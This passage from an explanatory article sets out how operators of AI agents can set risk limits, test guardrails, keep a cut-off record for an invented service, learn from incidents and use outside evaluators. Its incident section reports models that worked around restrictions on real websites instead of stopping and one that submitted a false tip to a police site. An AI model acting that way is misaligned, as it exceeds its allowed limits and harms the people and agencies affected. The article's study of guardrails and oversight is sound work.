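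Publishing a framework makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly, because outsiders can compare its versions. But this law and the European code address the largest risks from the most powerful models, so they don't help an operator decide whether to accept 10 or 100 lost customer databases a year.

### The argument over stated limits

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on AI risk, since the public bears much of it, but they also want companies to start experimenting with such limits now. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they could define it by a model's abilities instead of the probability of harm.

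One reason to state a limit as a level of risk is that risk concerns the harm itself. A company that restricts models by ability may restrict a harmless ability, or unintentionally be far stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. If it states both limits in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can divide its safety effort more consistently. A risk limit also obliges the company to act on its risk estimates, while leaving it free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

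The strongest objection is still that estimates of these risks are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. People also use general-purpose AI in far more ways than its developer can foresee or fairly be held responsible for. Any limit also requires awkward judgements that people will disagree on, such as how much to spend to save a life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

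A company can counter the temptation to produce low estimates by having different assessors estimate different steps of the same route to harm, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final figure. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another how much it helps with releasing it. An operator could divide the estimate for a leaked password in the same way. If a regulator imposed the limit, it would have to check each company's estimates and might need to make its own.

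The objection that risk estimates are poor is weaker for everyday harms from agents than for the catastrophes Koessler and colleagues consider. A service whose agents propose thousands of dangerous actions a year can measure how many its guardrail stops, but the objection still applies in full to harms that have never happened.

For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The developer starts with a risk limit, maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Testers can then check the ability, which is easier than estimating the risk each time. The limit should be only one consideration in setting the threshold, alongside expert judgement and sound engineering. The European Commission's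 code takes a similar approach, which is unsurprising because Anderljung was later a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it, as was Ziosi.

An operator can apply the same idea to an agent's tools. Suppose the invented service allots 2 of its 10 yearly harms to wrong payments and expects 400 dangerous payment requests a year. Its guardrail can then miss at most 0.5% of them. To be 95% confident of this, the operator needs about 600 dangerous test payments without a miss:

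0.995<sup>600</sup> ≈ 5%

Its staff would follow the rule that no agent may make payments until the guardrail has passed this test. Anyone can check whether it has passed without arguing about probabilities. But the rule depends on an accurate forecast of dangerous requests. If they doubled to 800, the test would need about 1,200 examples.

Ziosi and colleagues find that the usual sources of guidance on these questions are incomplete. Most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, and developers' newer safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The paper identifies who is best placed to solve each problem but deliberately proposes no solutions. It also leaves out record-keeping and monitoring to keep its scope manageable, although an operator needs both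 to keep a limit up to date.

### A record for the cut-off

The record below is for the invented service after its operator removed the most dangerous tools and asked customers what their agents may touch. Dangerous proposals have fallen from 10,000 a year to about 2,000. Every entry is invented.

| Entry | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Harm covered | Permanent loss or leak of important data, or a wrong payment above $50,000, whoever suffers it |
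| Unit | Serious harms a year across the whole service |
| Limit | At most 10; below 1, maintain existing protections |
| Cut-off | Block at a score of 12 or above, guardrail version 4 |
| Reasons | Customers preferred this limit to a slower service, and compensation is funded; the next stricter cut-off would prevent about 1 harm and add 3 million false blocks |
| Evidence | 5 misses in 3,000 new dangerous test actions; about 2,000 dangerous proposals a year |
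| Owner | Head of risk, who has no sales targets |
| Exceptions | One customer may send files to two named auditors until March 31, 2027; any harm counts towards the 10 |
| Review date | June 1, 2027 |
| Triggers for earlier review | New model, tool or guardrail version; more than 2,800 dangerous proposals a year; 4 serious harms in a quarter |

The estimated miss rate is about 0.17%, or 3 harms a year. This estimate is based on only 5 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.35%, or 7 harms a year. At 0.35%, 2,800 dangerous proposals would use up almost the whole budget, which is why 2,800 is one of the triggers. The guardrail blocks nearly all dangerous proposals, so the operator can estimate their number by having people examine a sample of blocked actions.

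Keeping reasons and evidence in separate rows follows the 1983 advice. If new tests show more misses, the owner changes the cut-off and leaves the limit at 10. Changing the limit itself requires new written reasons. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige a company to tell its board or regulator. The operator could likewise require the owner to tell the board whenever expected harms exceed 10.

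The record should also name the people this limit might harm. Customers agreed to it, but the clinic's patient didn't, so the operator should at least ask someone to argue the patient's side before the owner signs.

### Learning from incidents

A count of harms is a slow and noisy test of a cut-off. If the true rate is 7 harms a year, the operator will see 4 or more in about one of every ten quarters by chance. If the rate has risen to 20 a year, it will see 4 or more in about three of every four quarters. The trigger in the record will therefore cause some needless reviews and can miss a real problem for months. Near misses are more common, so counting them gives earlier warning.

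Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) shows why incidents that cause little harm deserve attention. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An operator that counted only serious harms would have recorded none of these incidents. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which reduces the opportunities for harm regardless of how well a guardrail performs.

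In July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Delay can do more harm than the original error. If a faulty update let through one serious harm a day and nobody noticed for two months, the invented service would have about 60 harms, which is six years of its harm budget. The operator should therefore measure how long it takes to discover each incident. It should also regularly sample allowed actions instead of waiting for complaints, because a customer who would soon notice missing money may never notice a leak.

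The right response depends on how the action got through. If the guardrail scored the action too low, the operator may need a lower cut-off or a better guardrail. Lowering the cut-off won't help if the action skipped the guardrail, and will help very little if the customer never stated the rule the agent broke. Engineers should add each incident to the test set, then retest the adjusted guardrail on both that set and new cases.

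### Outside testers

Outside testers have found weaknesses in Claude Code's guardrail that its developer had missed. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of them a more permanent role. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access much like employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

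Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR's staff may have similar access, but bank examiners have more authority because they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR's role is closer to that of the review panels proposed by the 1983 committee, which could have criticised an agency but not overruled it. Those panels would have reviewed assessments before the agency announced its plans, and the agency would have had to respond in public. AI companies could adopt both practices without giving up control of their products.

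A small operator is unlikely to have evaluators working in its offices, but it can pay an outside tester to attack its guardrail with cases its own staff haven't seen, and agree beforehand to publish the miss rate. The tester should see the whole record, including the exceptions. Otherwise it may test the guardrail only at its standard settings while some customers use looser ones.

### How limits slip

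Commercial pressure nearly always pushes towards a looser cut-off. Customers complain to the sales team about false blocks, but they rarely mention the times a block stopped an agent from deleting a database. The cut-off can then rise a few points at a time, in steps that seem too small to discuss. The operator should log every change and require a new test and the owner's written reasons for any loosening. In an emergency, staff should be able to tighten the cut-off at once and explain afterwards, much as the 1983 committee allowed agencies to do. They should still let agents finish or safely reverse jobs in progress.

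Exceptions can do more damage than a looser cut-off because they leave the official miss rate unchanged. Suppose the operator lets a few large customers skip the guardrail. Their agents propose 1% of the service's actions, but 100 of its 2,000 dangerous ones. All 100 go ahead, so the service has about 103 serious harms a year instead of 3, while the miss rate measured in its tests stays at 0.17%. An exception should have an end date and an estimate of the harm it adds, and that harm should count towards the same budget of 10.

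A number can also stay in use after the reasons for it are forgotten, as Kelly found when officials who used the one-in-a-million limit couldn't say where it came from. A review date helps only if missing it has a consequence. The operator could make the cut-off expire on that date and then require a person's approval for the riskiest tools until the owner renews the record. The review may find that a limit has become too strict. For example, if the service starts keeping a recoverable copy of every deleted file, many deletions will no longer be serious harms, and the guardrail can stop blocking them.
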